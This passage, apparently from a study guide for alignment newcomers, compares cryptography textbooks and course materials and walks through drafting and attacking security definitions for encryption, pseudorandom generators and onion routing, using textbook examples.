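Rosulek's version hides the order of the quantifiers. Goldreich's reader has to notice that *D* comes before "sufficiently large *n*", so the length at which security begins may differ for each attack. A generator that outputs only zeros for seeds shorter than 1,000 bits, but is excellent for longer ones, therefore satisfies Goldreich's definition. It also satisfies Rosulek's, because "negligible" contains the same clause about large *n*, but someone reading two short programs is unlikely to spot this.

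Goldreich and Rosulek also use the term "pseudorandom generator" differently. For Goldreich, a function that fails the second condition isn't a pseudorandom generator. The slides for *Pseudorandomness II*, a Johns Hopkins lecture of 5 February 2026, follow the same convention. Rosulek defines when a generator is secure, which leaves room for insecure ones, as Rogaway's syntax does. A teacher who uses two books should warn students if their conventions differ.

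### Asymptotic or concrete

A "small" advantage can be defined asymptotically or concretely. Goldreich uses the asymptotic convention, as do Katz and Lindell. The best-known text that uses the concrete convention is the lecture notes of Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway. Rosulek teaches both, starting with the concrete.

University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) gives a short concrete definition of a pseudorandom generator. A function from *k* bits to *m* bits, with *m* larger than *k*, is an ε-pseudorandom generator against size-*S* circuits if every circuit of size at most *S* outputs 1 with probabilities that differ by less than ε when given the function's output on a random seed and when given a random *m*-bit string. The definition covers a single function at a single length, with no "sufficiently large" condition. Under it, the generator that outputs zeros for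 short seeds is useless at those lengths, as common sense suggests.

A concrete definition requires someone to choose *S* and ε, and some choices are impossible to satisfy. Suppose *G* stretches 100 bits to 200. A circuit can store a million of *G*'s possible outputs and output 1 if its input is one of them. It needs roughly 200 gates for each stored string, or 200 million in all. If the million outputs are distinct, it outputs 1 on a real output with probability at least 10⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 2⁻⁸⁰, and almost never on a random string. So no such generator can be secure with *S* at 200 million and ε at 2⁻⁹⁰. Readers of an asymptotic definition can skip this arithmetic, because the advantage of an attack like this one is negligible at large *n*.

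In alignment, it makes sense to learn the concrete form of definitions first, because a trained model has a fixed size and we can't ask how its security changes as a key length grows. This reason matters less in cryptography. Readers will still need the asymptotic form, since much of the theory they will want to read uses it.

### What to read in Rosulek, and in which edition

Chapter 1 of *The Joy of Cryptography* introduces an attack scenario on page 8, which is a short program that specifies what the victim does and what the adversary may choose and see. A complete security claim follows on page 12. Chapters 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the opening of chapter 8 total about 120 pages, according to the table of contents. Rosulek used to cover the whole 286-page 2021 draft in a ten-week quarter, and at that pace these sections would take a little over four weeks.

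Chapter 2 is the only one that nobody should skim, because it explains libraries, which every later definition uses. Chapter 3, on splitting a secret among several people, has a star and can wait. The first three sections of chapter 4 explain the concrete approach, the asymptotic approach and indistinguishability. The last two, on a proof technique and the probability of coincidences, matter mainly to people who will write proofs. Chapter 5 covers pseudorandom generators, and its section on attacking bad ones is more useful to someone drafting definitions than the one on extending a generator's output. The first two sections of chapter 8 cover the chosen-plaintext definition, message-length leakage and the failure of deterministic encryption.

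After that, a reader can treat the book as a collection of definitions. Most later chapters have a section headed "Defining" or "Security definitions" near the beginning, and those on chosen-ciphertext attacks (9.2), hash functions (10.1) and signatures (16.1) show how to apply the method to other goals. Someone who only wants to write definitions can skip chapters 13 to 15, which are mostly about groups and RSA, and chapters 17, 18 and 20, which are about messaging apps, key exchange and quantum computers.

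The exercises suit this purpose unusually well. Four of the 18 in chapter 1 change something about the one-time pad and tell the reader to "update the formal attack scenario", which is practice in redrafting. In one, Alice refuses to use the all-zeros key because it would leave her message unchanged. Students who rewrite the scenario find that the ciphertext can now never equal the message, so the precaution leaks information.

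Readers need to check which edition they have. Rosulek announced the 2026 edition on his site as a complete rewrite and described the free 2021 PDF as deprecated. The new edition is free to read online, and MIT Press sells it in print. The chapter numbers have changed, with chosen-plaintext attacks moving from chapter 7 to chapter 8. LibreTexts hosts the old edition but adds one to each chapter number, so the pseudorandom generator from chapter 5 is on a page numbered 6.1. Even teachers can mix the editions up. In *Applied Cryptography*, the website of a summer course, Kobeissi (2026) assigns both a "Chapter 0" that is an appendix in the new printed edition and a chapter 17 that the old edition did not have.

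In the 2021 preface to his book, Rosulek requires discrete mathematics, including basic probability and proof techniques, and recommends a course on algorithms. The publisher's description lists only a small amount of programming as a prerequisite. The preface is older, but it is the safer guide for planning a class. In it, Rosulek attributes students' difficulties more to abstraction than to mathematics.

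### When another book fits better

The most complete free alternative is Boneh and Shoup's *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2023), now at version 0.6. The book presents a definition as an attack game, in which a challenger interacts with the adversary in one of two experiments, and the advantage measures how differently the adversary behaves in the two. Chapter 2 gives the first full definition, and chapter 3 defines pseudorandom generators. The opening sections of chapters 5 (chosen-plaintext attacks), 6 (message integrity) and 9 (authenticated encryption) add stronger adversaries and new goals. A newcomer can skip most of chapter 4, which is about how block ciphers work, and Part II, which is mostly public-key cryptography.

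In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (2018), Boneh and Shoup advise beginners to skip the detailed proofs on a first reading, and perhaps also the "mathematical details" sections, which explore nuances of certain definitions. That is good advice for someone who wants to know how cryptographic systems work. A reader who wants to write definitions should skip the proofs but still go back to the mathematical details.

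Someone studying alone may care more about checking answers. Katz and Lindell's is the only one of these books with published solutions that students can buy. Katz's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography, Revised Third Edition Student Solutions Manual* (2026) answers all the even-numbered exercises in 74 pages, while the full manual is for instructors who adopt the book. The textbook isn't free, and its current edition, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (CRC Press, 2025), is 640 pages long. Chapter 1 explains why definitions, assumptions and proofs are separate, chapter 2 defines perfect secrecy, chapter 3 moves to computational security, and the opening of chapter 4 adds authentication. Readers can skip chapter 7, on practical constructions, and the later number theory.

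Rosulek provides no solutions to the exercises, and Boneh and Shoup's download page doesn't offer any either. This matters less than it used to. On the page for *Introduction to Cryptography* (2026), a graduate course at New York University, Nir Bitansky warns students that AI can probably solve all their homework. Bitansky allows them to use it if they disclose it, but sets an exam consisting mostly of variants of the homework. A solitary learner has no exam, so the sensible way to use a model is to write an attempt first and then have the model criticise it.

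Bellare and Rogaway's free notes suit readers who want security measured in numbers. They have the same title as Katz and Lindell's book, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, so a reading list should name the authors. Alexandra Boldyreva's *CS 6260 Applied Cryptography* (2026), a Georgia Tech syllabus, calls them a "(slightly outdated) textbook". Presumably the selection of ciphers and standards has aged, since the definitions don't depend on those. The chapters worth reading are those on pseudorandom functions and symmetric encryption. Newcomers can skim the chapter on block ciphers and skip the number theory.

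Rafael Pass and abhi shelat's free notes, *A Course in Cryptography*, are a middle option between Rosulek and Goldreich. The notes define perfect secrecy in the first chapter, then cover one-way functions and indistinguishability in an asymptotic style much like Goldreich's, in far fewer pages. Chapters 1 and 3 and the definitions at the start of chapter 2 are enough for a first reading. The later chapters on computing with hidden inputs and on composing protocols are for readers who plan to become cryptographers.

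Brzuska and Lipiäinen's *Companion* works best alongside another book, because they wrote it for looking up definitions quickly. Section 3 defines eight basic objects in one notation, from one-way functions to public-key encryption. Section 1.1 is worth reading because few textbooks discuss what makes a definition good. Brzuska and Lipiäinen want anyone who proposes a definition to discuss which choices were necessary, arbitrary or merely convenient. They also want models to exclude "trivial attacks", which no system could prevent. Section 2.3 explains the game framework. The proofs in sections 4 to 6 can wait, and the exercises belong to the course they wrote the book for. The July 2025 version still has a missing cross-reference, so a teacher should get the latest copy from Brzuska or Lipiäinen.

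### The case for Goldreich

A hard text can explain why a definition is the right one, which gentler books often leave to intuition. In the eighth lecture of a 2001 course, Goldreich defined secure encryption in two ways and proved the definitions equivalent. Semantic security means, roughly, that whatever an efficient adversary can work out about a message from its ciphertext, it could have worked out without the ciphertext. Indistinguishability is the game with two chosen messages. A student who has followed the proof knows that this guessing game fully captures the idea of learning nothing from a ciphertext. Anyone who drafts a new game needs to check it in the same way against a separate statement of the goal.

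Goldreich also writes at length about the "definitional stage" of solving a problem. He argues that listing every undesired situation is infeasible and prone to error, so a designer should describe an imaginary ideal system and require the real one to behave like it. He also warns that writing a definition doesn't show that anything can satisfy it, and that people can easily define impossible objects without noticing. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It was far from obvious that such proofs existed until researchers constructed one. Both points apply to alignment, where people often write requirements before anyone knows how to meet them.

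Goldreich's book requires less background than its reputation suggests. He asks for basic knowledge of algorithms, computability and elementary probability, and says that number theory "is not really required". He thinks readers understand concepts best when they are presented separately from particular ciphers, so a reader who wants definitions without ciphers is close to his intended audience.

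Goldreich's textbook takes a long time to work through. The first volume doesn't define encryption or signatures, and Goldreich says that a course based on it alone couldn't count as a stand-alone course in cryptography. His plan for a semester of 28 one-hour lectures reaches encryption in lecture 16, after four lectures on one-way functions, five on pseudorandom generators and five on zero-knowledge proofs. Students spend much of that time on other people's proofs. If Christiano is right that formalizing problems is the useful practice, a newcomer could spend two months with Goldreich and do very little of it.

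A shorter route through the book covers the definitions of one-way functions (section 2.2), of indistinguishability and pseudorandom generators (3.2 and 3.3), and of interactive and zero-knowledge proofs (4.2.1 and 4.3.1), then skips to the opening of the encryption chapter in the second volume. Newcomers can leave the proof that weak one-way functions imply strong ones (2.3) and the work on hard-core predicates (2.5) to people who plan to do cryptography. Goldreich's teaching notes, free for classroom use, summarise the first eight lectures of his 2001 course, although he says he didn't proofread them carefully. For most newcomers, his notes on indistinguishability and encryption would make a good second text after Rosulek's first five chapters. People who want to work on the undetectability of backdoors will eventually need much more of the book.

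| Text | Background | Form of definitions | First full definition | Exercises and solutions | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosulek | Discrete mathematics, a little programming | Pairs of programs; concrete, then asymptotic | Chapter 1 | Many, some on revising definitions; no solutions | Website yes, print no |
| Boneh and Shoup | Probability; appendices for the rest | Attack games, usually two experiments; asymptotic details kept separate | Chapter 2 | In every chapter; no solutions | Yes |
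| Katz and Lindell | Probability and basic algorithms | Success games; asymptotic | Chapter 2 | In every chapter; even-numbered solutions on sale | No |
| Bellare and Rogaway | Algorithms and basic probability | Two worlds, measured by advantage; concrete | After block ciphers | Problems; no solutions | Yes |
| Pass and shelat | Proofs and probability | Probability statements; asymptotic | Chapter 1 | Teacher should supply them | Yes |
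| Brzuska and Lipiäinen | No particular subject | Pairs of games in pseudocode, with a security parameter | Section 3.1, page 23 | Separate, in a course | Yes |
| Goldreich | Algorithms, computability, probability | Probability statements; asymptotic | One-way functions, section 2.2; encryption in volume 2 | With hints; no full solutions | Book no, teaching notes yes |

### What courses assigned in 2026

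No single book is standard in syllabuses from 2026. Kobeissi requires Rosulek's book and *Serious Cryptography*, Jean-Philippe Aumasson's guide for practitioners. Kobeissi's free slides follow Rosulek's libraries. Boldyreva prefers lecture videos, with Bellare and Rogaway's notes as background, and lists Boneh and Shoup, Katz and Lindell, and a book by Nigel Smart for students who want more. Eldridge and Hegde's *Modern Cryptography* (2026), a spring course at Johns Hopkins, has no required text but recommends Boneh and Shoup and assigns sections from their book. Its other references include Pass and shelat, Bellare and Rogaway, Katz and Lindell, and both of Goldreich's volumes. Bitansky doesn't follow a single textbook either.

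These courses train people who will use or study cryptography, so their choices are weak evidence about what an alignment newcomer should read. Boldyreva's aims come closest to what a newcomer needs, since she wants students to understand what "secure" means and how to measure it. She tells them they won't learn the internal details of block ciphers.

The courses agree more on the order of topics than on which book to use. At Johns Hopkins, the second class covered perfect secrecy, the fourth covered computational security, and pseudorandom generators followed by early February. Bitansky's autumn schedule follows the same order over four weeks. Moraitaki and Pulling's *Crypto Basics 1* (2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, goes from perfect secrecy to pseudorandom generators in one lecture. Rosulek uses the same order, while Goldreich begins with one-way functions.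 A teacher building a short reading list from several books would do well to keep the common order, so that students can look for help in almost any set of notes.

### Easier introductions

Boldyreva advises students who can't recall what a permutation, a sample space, a random variable, conditional probability or big-O notation means to review these topics and take the course later. The same test works for most of these books. Students who fail it can still learn the vocabulary of attackers and keys first.

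For pseudorandomness, CS 161's *Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a chapter of the free textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, begins with a coin that comes up heads 99% of the time. The coin is random, but a guess of heads is nearly always right, and cryptography needs randomness that nobody can predict. University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) starts from the dictionary meaning of "pseudo" and explains why "appears random but isn't" doesn't quite fit what cryptographers mean. No Starch Press' *Randomness*, a free sample chapter of *Serious Cryptography*, explains that randomness is a property of the process that produces a string of bits, not of the string itself. Formal definitions are hard to follow without this point, which is why both Rosulek and Goldreich compare two ways of generating strings and never ask whether one particular string looks random.

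Readers who prefer stories could try *Real-World Cryptography* (Manning), which introduces encryption through a Queen Alice who has to send Lord Bob a letter by a messenger she doesn't trust. Teachers may get more from CyBOK's *Cryptography* (2021), a survey aimed at instructors deciding how deeply to cover each topic.

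## Drafting a definition step by step

Textbooks mostly print definitions that have survived, so a student can read dozens of them without seeing how anyone writes one. A teacher can show the process by drafting a definition in front of the class, in seven steps:

1. Say the goal in a sentence of ordinary prose.
2. Fix the syntax.
3. State the correctness condition.
4. List the adversary's powers.
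5. Write the winning condition.
6. Remove trivial wins.
7. Try to satisfy the draft with a useless scheme.

If a useless scheme satisfies the draft, the class goes back, changes one line and tries again.

Syntax comes early, as Rogaway advises in *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019). He thinks cryptographers give it far too little attention. The syntax limits which security properties anyone can express, so an author who neglects it may be unable to write down the goal. For step 4, Pierre Karpman's 2023 lecture *Definitions* has a useful checklist about the adversary: whether it only listens or also interferes, whether it has physical access to the machine, and how much time, memory and data it has. For step 5, Karpman uses advantage to measure an adversary that must tell two situations apart, and plain probability of success to measure one that must find something, such as a forged signature.

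Katz and Lindell use step 7 in their own teaching. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* they describe asking students, many times, how to define secure encryption. The answers often come in the same order, and Katz and Lindell have a counterexample to each. This observation comes from teaching experience, not a study, but it is enough for a teacher to prepare the counterexamples in advance.

### Drafts that useless schemes satisfy

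For encryption, the first four steps go quickly. The goal is that someone who intercepts a ciphertext learns nothing about the message. The syntax is KeyGen, Enc and Dec, and correctness requires Dec to recover the message. To begin with, the adversary sees one ciphertext and can do nothing else. The trouble starts with the winning condition, and three bad schemes are enough to show why:

```
Enc1(k, m):  return m
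Enc2(k, m):  return (first half of m, second half of m XOR k)
Enc3(k, m):  return (m XOR k, 1 if m > 75000, otherwise 0)
```

In each scheme the key is a string of fair coin flips. Enc3 encrypts five-digit salaries, written in binary. All three schemes are correct, because someone with the key can always recover the message.

Students usually answer first that no adversary should be able to find the key. Enc1 satisfies this perfectly because its ciphertext doesn't depend on the key, but it publishes the message, which the key is only a means of protecting. Katz and Lindell expect students to object that they meant something else, and reply that this is the point of the exercise.

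A scheme can also leak most of its key and still be secure, so the amount of the key that leaks is a poor guide to security. Michele Ciampi's 2023 Edinburgh lecture, adapted from Katz's slides and also called *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, makes this point. Suppose KeyGen picks 1,000 random bits, and Enc uses the last 100 as a one-time pad and sends the other 900 alongside the ciphertext. The adversary learns 90% of the key but nothing about the message.

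The second answer is that no adversary should be able to find the message. Enc2 satisfies this as long as the second half of the message is hard to guess, although anyone can read the first half. Katz and Lindell's example is an employment contract, which is mostly standard text. If the salary is in the part that leaks, encrypting the contract doesn't protect it. Martin Albrecht's lecture *Definitions!* presents the same two failures in a few lines of Python each. This is a good format to copy because students who have to write the useless scheme as a program must make their objection precise.

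Their third answer is that no adversary should be able to determine any character of the message. Enc3 reveals only whether a salary is above $75,000, which doesn't settle any of the five digits. It does change the odds. If every five-digit salary is equally likely, the chance that the first digit is 8 is one in nine before the adversary sees the ciphertext, and about 40% once it knows that the salary is above the threshold. (The threshold needs some care. Katz and Lindell use $100,000, and if a class writes salaries with six digits, learning that one is below $100,000 gives away that its first digit is 0.)

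The fourth answer, that no adversary should learn anything "meaningful", fails because a security game must decide whether the adversary has won, and nobody can write a program that checks whether information is meaningful. Katz and Lindell object that what counts as meaningful depends on the application. They want a definition that suffices for every application, because encryption ends up in general-purpose libraries whose developers can't foresee every use. A narrower definition may be enough for a system with one known use, and Katz and Lindell advise against always choosing the most secure scheme, because a weaker one may be faster.

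Katz and Lindell's final version is that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. They add the proviso "when formulated properly", which is needed because no scheme satisfies the sentence as it stands. If the message is a standard contract, for example, an adversary can work out most of it without seeing the ciphertext. The wording in Ciampi's lecture fixes this by requiring that the ciphertext give the attacker no information about the message beyond what it already knew.

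### From the sentence to the game

"No additional information" means that the adversary knows no more after seeing the ciphertext than it did before. To turn that into a program, the drafter has to specify what the adversary knew before. In the two-message game, the adversary chooses both messages, so beforehand it knows everything except which one the game will encrypt. It can guess that with probability 1/2, and any extra success must come from the ciphertext.

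Katz and Lindell suggest three ways of checking a new definition, borrowed from Alan Turing's defence of his mathematical model of computing. The drafter can ask whether the definition implies what people intuitively expect, prove it equivalent to an older definition that people already trust, or check that it rules out well-known attacks. The third check is easy to do in class with the three bad schemes. Against Enc1, the adversary submits any two messages and reads the ciphertext. Against Enc2, it submits two messages with different first halves, and against Enc3, it submits salaries of $60,000 and $90,000. Its advantage is 1 each time, so the game rules out every scheme that satisfied the earlier drafts.

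A class can then ask whether the game also guarantees the properties that the earlier drafts required. It guarantees the first draft's requirement, that nobody can find the key, once the adversary may ask for many encryptions. If some algorithm could find the key from encryptions of messages it chose, an adversary could run that algorithm, decrypt the ciphertext it has to identify, and win whenever the algorithm succeeds. The first draft's requirement was reasonable but too weak to be the definition.

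### Letting the adversary ask for many encryptions

So far KeyGen has produced a key for a single message. Real users encrypt many messages under one key, and attackers sometimes influence the messages. Nadia Heninger's winter 2026 course *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* at the University of California, San Diego, gives two examples. During the Second World War, the British laid mines at particular places, hoping the Germans would send encrypted messages naming those places. Today, an attacker's code on a web page can make a visitor's browser open encrypted connections.

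The class therefore returns to step 4 and gives the adversary more power:

```
many_messages(A):
    k := KeyGen()                    // one key for the whole game
    b := fair coin flip
    A may call encrypt as often as it likes:
        encrypt(m0, m1):             // two messages of equal length
            return Enc(k, m_b)
    A outputs a guess g
    A wins if g = b
```

The chosen-plaintext attack on the one-time pad also works in this game, and it works against any deterministic Enc, meaning one that always turns the same key and message into the same ciphertext. The adversary picks two different messages of equal length, *x* and *y*. It calls encrypt(*x*, *x*), then encrypt(*x*, *y*), and compares the results.

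| Hidden bit *b* | Result of encrypt(*x*, *x*) | Result of encrypt(*x*, *y*) | Comparison | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enc(*k*, *x*) | Enc(*k*, *x*) | same | 0 |
| 1 | Enc(*k*, *x*) | Enc(*k*, *y*) | different | 1 |

When *b* is 1 the ciphertexts must differ, because otherwise Dec couldn't recover both *x* and *y*. The adversary therefore always guesses right, and its advantage is 1. Rosulek (2021), in *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, recommends checking whether a proposed scheme is deterministic before any other analysis.

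Students may wonder whether noticing a repeated message does any harm. In Albrecht's example, Bob asks Alice, without encryption, whether she likes pizza, and she sends back an encrypted yes. He then asks whether she wants to commit crimes, and an eavesdropper sees her send the same ciphertext.

Rosulek describes three ways to make repeated messages look different when encrypted. Enc can use fresh randomness, or it can keep a record, though this breaks if a ciphertext gets lost on the way. It can also take an extra input called a nonce, which the user supplies and must never repeat.

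Choosing nonces takes the class back to step 2, because Enc now has the syntax Enc(*k*, *v*, *m*), where *v* is the nonce. The correctness condition and the game both have to include *v*. Rosulek lets the adversary choose the nonces but returns an error if it repeats one. The adversary supplies a single nonce with each pair of messages, so the nonce is the same whether *b* is 0 or 1, and the scheme doesn't have to hide it. In general, a scheme need not hide anything that is the same in both versions of the game. Students can use this principle to work out what somebody else's definition leaves unprotected.

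The definition also assumes, by returning an error for repeated nonces, that users never repeat them, but they do. Heninger's example is WEP, an old standard for protecting Wi-Fi. Its equivalent of a nonce was only 24 bits long, so the chance of a repeat was 50% after about 5,000 packets. Rogaway describes a stronger definition in which the adversary may reuse a nonce as long as it doesn't repeat an entire request. The drawback is that encryption must read the whole message before producing the first bit of ciphertext. Otherwise, an adversary could use one nonce to encrypt two messages that differ only at the end and see that the ciphertexts begin alike.

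### Checking that something can satisfy the draft

Each time the class gives the adversary another power, it should also ask whether any scheme still meets the definition. For the many-message game, Heninger's two-line scheme does. Let *F* be a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key *k* whose outputs no efficient adversary can tell from random strings. To encrypt *m*, pick a random string *r* and send *r* together with *F*(*k*, *r*) XOR *m*. If *F* were random, the adversary would learn something only if the *r* in the ciphertext under attack also appeared in another ciphertext. With *n*-bit strings and *Q* requests for other encryptions, that happens with probability at most *Q*/2ⁿ, which is 2⁻⁸⁸ for 128-bit strings and 2⁴⁰ requests (about a trillion).

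Goldreich's warning that people can easily define impossible objects applies even to drafts that sound modest. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) gives the example of a hash function that turns strings of any length into 160 bits. The natural way to define collision resistance is to require that no efficient algorithm can output two different strings with the same hash. But there are twice as many 161-bit strings as possible hashes, so such pairs exist, and a program with one pair written into its code can print it immediately. No such hash function meets the requirement, even if nobody knows a colliding pair.

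Theorists usually respond by changing the syntax. They define a large family of hash functions and require that no efficient algorithm can find a matching pair for a randomly chosen member. Rogaway thinks this misdescribes the functions people use, which don't come in families. He prefers to keep the single function and change the theorems, so that each one gives an explicit method for turning an attack on a protocol into a matching pair. Outside cryptography, the requirement "no efficient algorithm outputs a prompt that makes this model misbehave" has the same flaw, because if such a prompt exists, so does a short program that prints it.

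### Trivial wins and how to exclude them

Suppose the adversary may also ask for decryptions. This is a reasonable power to grant, since a real attacker can often send ciphertexts to a server and watch what it does with them. But the adversary can now take the ciphertext it is supposed to identify, ask for its decryption and win against any scheme at all. There are three ways to repair the game:

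- Forbid the query. The definition covers only adversaries that never make it.
- Deny credit. The adversary may ask whatever it likes, but at the end the game looks back over what happened and doesn't count a win that used the forbidden query.
- Silence the oracle. (An oracle is a subroutine that the adversary can call but can't look inside.) The game answers the offending query with an error symbol, whatever the hidden bit is.

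Albrecht's game for this case keeps a list of the ciphertexts it has produced from pairs of different messages, and returns an error if the adversary asks to decrypt one of them. It leaves ciphertexts from pairs of identical messages off the list, because decrypting them reveals nothing about the hidden bit.

Each of the repairs takes a line or two for ordinary encryption. Rogaway's example of a harder case is onion encryption, which the anonymity network Tor uses. The sender passes a message through several relay computers so that no single relay knows both who sent it and where it is going. The sender shares a key with each relay and encrypts the message once with each key, and each relay removes one layer of encryption. Rogaway and Yusi Zhang found that people understood the technique well but hadn't stated exactly what it was for.

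Their first draft compares two games. In the real game, encrypt(*m*) returns the layered ciphertext, and relay(*i*, *c*) returns whatever relay *i* produces from *c*. In the ideal game, encrypt and every relay but the last return random bits, and the last relay always reports an error. If no adversary can tell the two games apart, the scheme hides its messages, and the last relay doesn't turn a bogus ciphertext into a message.

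The draft has about six lines of code per game, and it's wrong. With three relays, the adversary can run this program:

```
c0 := encrypt(m)
c1 := relay(1, c0)
c2 := relay(2, c1)
c3 := relay(3, c2)
output 1 if c3 = m, otherwise 0
```

In the real game *c3* is always *m*, and in the ideal game it is always an error, so the advantage is 1. The adversary only used the network normally to deliver a message it already knew.

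The drafter could forbid this, deny credit for it or silence the last relay, but each repair needs a rule that identifies the offending queries. The adversary should still be free to query relays 1 and 2 and to send tampered ciphertexts to the last relay. The sender and the relays also remember earlier traffic, so the order of the queries matters. Rogaway found that a rule covering all this complicated the code so much that it was hard to tell whether the code was right.

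Rogaway and Zhang propose deriving the rule from the correctness condition. The game goes silent exactly when the adversary's earlier queries, together with correctness, leave only one possible answer in the real game. In the attack above, the values of *c1* and *c2* depend on the scheme, so the game reveals them. But every correct scheme must then return *m* as *c3*, so the game returns the error symbol in both versions and the attack no longer works. The drafter writes only the correctness condition and the two short games. Rogaway concedes that anyone could rewrite silencing as one of the other repairs and that the choice may be a matter of taste. Deriving the rule automatically seems more valuable than silencing itself, because it removes the part of the definition where mistakes are most likely.

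It also gives students a way to argue about whether a win is trivial. If a student proposes excluding the attack on deterministic encryption, for example, others can point out that it exposes a real weakness, because correctness doesn't require two encryptions of *x* to be equal and schemes with fresh randomness defeat it.

The rule that both messages must have the same length is less clear-cut. Correctness doesn't force a scheme to reveal length, since users can pad short messages, so cryptographers are choosing to exclude wins based on length. That choice has a drawback. Albrecht shows a function that compresses a message and then encrypts it with a secure scheme. An adversary can submit 1,000 copies of the letter "a" and 1,000 random letters. The messages have equal length, but the first compresses to almost nothing, so the ciphertexts differ greatly in size and the adversary wins. The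 combination fails the definition even though the encryption step meets it, and a programmer who knows only that the encryption is "secure" would have no reason to expect that.

Excluding too many of the adversary's queries is as bad as excluding too few. If the game refused every decryption request, the adversary would lose its extra power and the definition would be no stronger than before. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare made this kind of mistake in a definition for protocols that give two parties a fresh shared key over a network the adversary controls. At some point in the game, the adversary receives either the real key or a random one and must say which it is. Their definition allowed no queries after that. Charles Rackoff then found a protocol that met the definition but whose key was not safe to use in certain applications. Bellare and Rogaway fixed the definition by letting the adversary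 keep making queries after it had seen the key.

### Comparing a scheme with an ideal

The two-message game asks the adversary to tell two encryptions apart. Another common form of definition follows Goldreich's advice to start from an ideal system, and requires the real one to reveal no more than the ideal does. To make this precise, cryptographers use a simulator, an algorithm that receives only the permitted information and has to produce a convincing fake. For one-time encryption the permitted information is the length of the message:

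```
real(m):                     ideal(m):
    k := KeyGen()                return Sim(length of m)
    return Enc(k, m)
```

A scheme is secure in this sense if there is an efficient simulator Sim for which no permitted adversary can tell the two programs apart, even though the adversary chooses *m*. For the one-time pad, Sim outputs a random string of the right length, and the two programs behave identically. So an adversary that has only the length can run Sim itself and do anything it could have done with the ciphertext.

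Every simulator fails for Enc3, the salary scheme. The adversary flips a coin to choose $60,000 or $90,000, then checks whether the last bit of the output is correct for that salary. In the real program, the bit is always correct. Sim receives the same length for both salaries, so its bit is correct half the time, and the adversary's advantage is 1/2.

This form is most useful when a system can't avoid leaking something, because users can see from the simulator's input exactly what a scheme may leak. Rogaway's example is garbling, which scrambles a program so that someone can run it on a scrambled input and, ideally, learn only the output. Practical methods always leak at least the program's size as well, and some leak its whole structure. His definition therefore includes a function that specifies the permitted leak, and the simulator gets that function's result along with the output.

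He also defined garbling privacy with a pair of inputs, like the two-message game. A scheme that meets the simulator version also meets the paired version, and the converse holds under a modest extra condition, so the choice is often a matter of convenience. Rogaway doubts, though, that simulators suit every problem. He thinks they match people's intuition well for zero-knowledge proofs but are more of a technical device in other problems, such as distributing keys. A beginner would probably do best to draft a game first and try a simulator when the hard part is saying what may leak.

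### Revising a finished definition

Rogaway has written about definitions for a general audience at least three times since 2004, and his firmest view is that people construct them rather than discover them. His best evidence is his own work on shared-key encryption. In the late 1990s he believed there was only one reasonable way to define it, with an algorithm that takes a key and a message and may use random bits. He later came to prefer a syntax in which encryption is deterministic and takes two more inputs, one that changes with each message and one for information, such as a network address, that needs protection from tampering but not secrecy. The new security definition also requires that nobody can forge a valid ciphertext. He made the change partly because engineers had long assumed that their encryption detected tampering when it didn't. In terms of the seven steps, he went back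 and revised the goal.

He also tells readers to challenge anyone who says a definition can't be wrong, since a definition can fail to describe what people need. In his work on shared keys, he and Bellare had to specify which two participants in a busy network counted as partners. One version used a device with little intuitive meaning, which he regretted almost at once and later replaced. He concludes that choices without a strong intuition behind them are usually wrong, and that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor decisions or outright errors. A teacher can share this with students discouraged by a failed third draft.

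It is harder to say how to judge a definition. Rogaway prefers to wait and see how many people use it and whether they do interesting work with it. This doesn't help a student with a new draft, and popularity can mislead, since Rogaway himself criticizes a definition of online encryption that cryptographers adopted quickly. Katz and Lindell's checks are more practical, but they can't show that a definition covers every real attack. Some schemes with sound proofs failed on smart cards because attackers could work out the key by measuring the card's power consumption, which the definition didn't cover. Katz and Lindell argue that the definition was still worth having because it let people see what had gone wrong and add the missing attacker ability.

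Rogaway's favourite evidence that the effort is worthwhile is an encryption method that the US National Security Agency published in 2001. It was supposed to provide both secrecy and protection against forgery. Rogaway, who says he isn't a skilled code-breaker, broke it while reading the specification, and he attributes this to knowing the definition it had to meet. In 2004 he said the break took him less than a day, in 2012 a couple of hours, and in 2019 minutes, but other researchers also broke the method right away.

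## Exercises that attack and test definitions

Newcomers can practise what Rogaway did to the NSA's method on much smaller problems, and attacks are the natural place to start. Rosulek explains in the preface on LibreTexts that nobody can demonstrate security by example, because security concerns a system's behaviour on every possible input. Insecurity is easier to show because one program with a large advantage is enough, and a student working alone can run the program to check the answer.

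### Break a scheme

Let *G* be a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches 100 bits to 200, and let *G*₁(*s*) be *G*(*s*) with a 0 added at the end. The exercise is to decide whether *G*₁ is secure too.

*G*₁ isn't a pseudorandom generator. A program that outputs 1 if the last bit is 0 has an advantage of 1/2, just as it did against the one-time pad with an added 0. A student may correctly object that the other 200 bits are as good as before, but the definition covers the whole output, and anyone who uses *G*₁ as a pad sends the last bit of the message unencrypted.

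An answer needs both probabilities that the program outputs 1, here 1 for an output of *G*₁ and 1/2 for a random string. The first alone is not enough, because a program that outputs 1 on every string also outputs 1 on everything *G*₁ produces, and its advantage is 0.

Rosulek's preface describes a less obvious flaw, in which the XOR of a ciphertext's first two blocks always equals the XOR of the third and fourth. Nobody would notice this by reading sample ciphertexts, but a short program can XOR all four blocks and output 1 if the result is all zeros. These ciphertexts always pass that test, while a random string with 128-bit blocks passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the program's advantage is almost 1.

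The next exercise asks for a judgement as well as an attack. Here are two ways of getting a longer output from *G*, where *x* and *y* are the two halves of *G*(*s*):

```
H1(s):  (x, y) := G(s);  return x followed by G(y)
H2(s):  (x, y) := G(s);  return x, then y, then G(y)
```

*H*₂ is insecure. An adversary can read *y* from the output, run *G* on it and compare the result with the last 200 bits. They always match for *H*₂, but for a random string they match with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The attack works without breaking *G*, because the adversary may run any algorithm in the scheme and *H*₂'s output includes a seed. *H*₁ doesn't output *y* and is secure, but showing that requires a proof.

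### Separate two definitions

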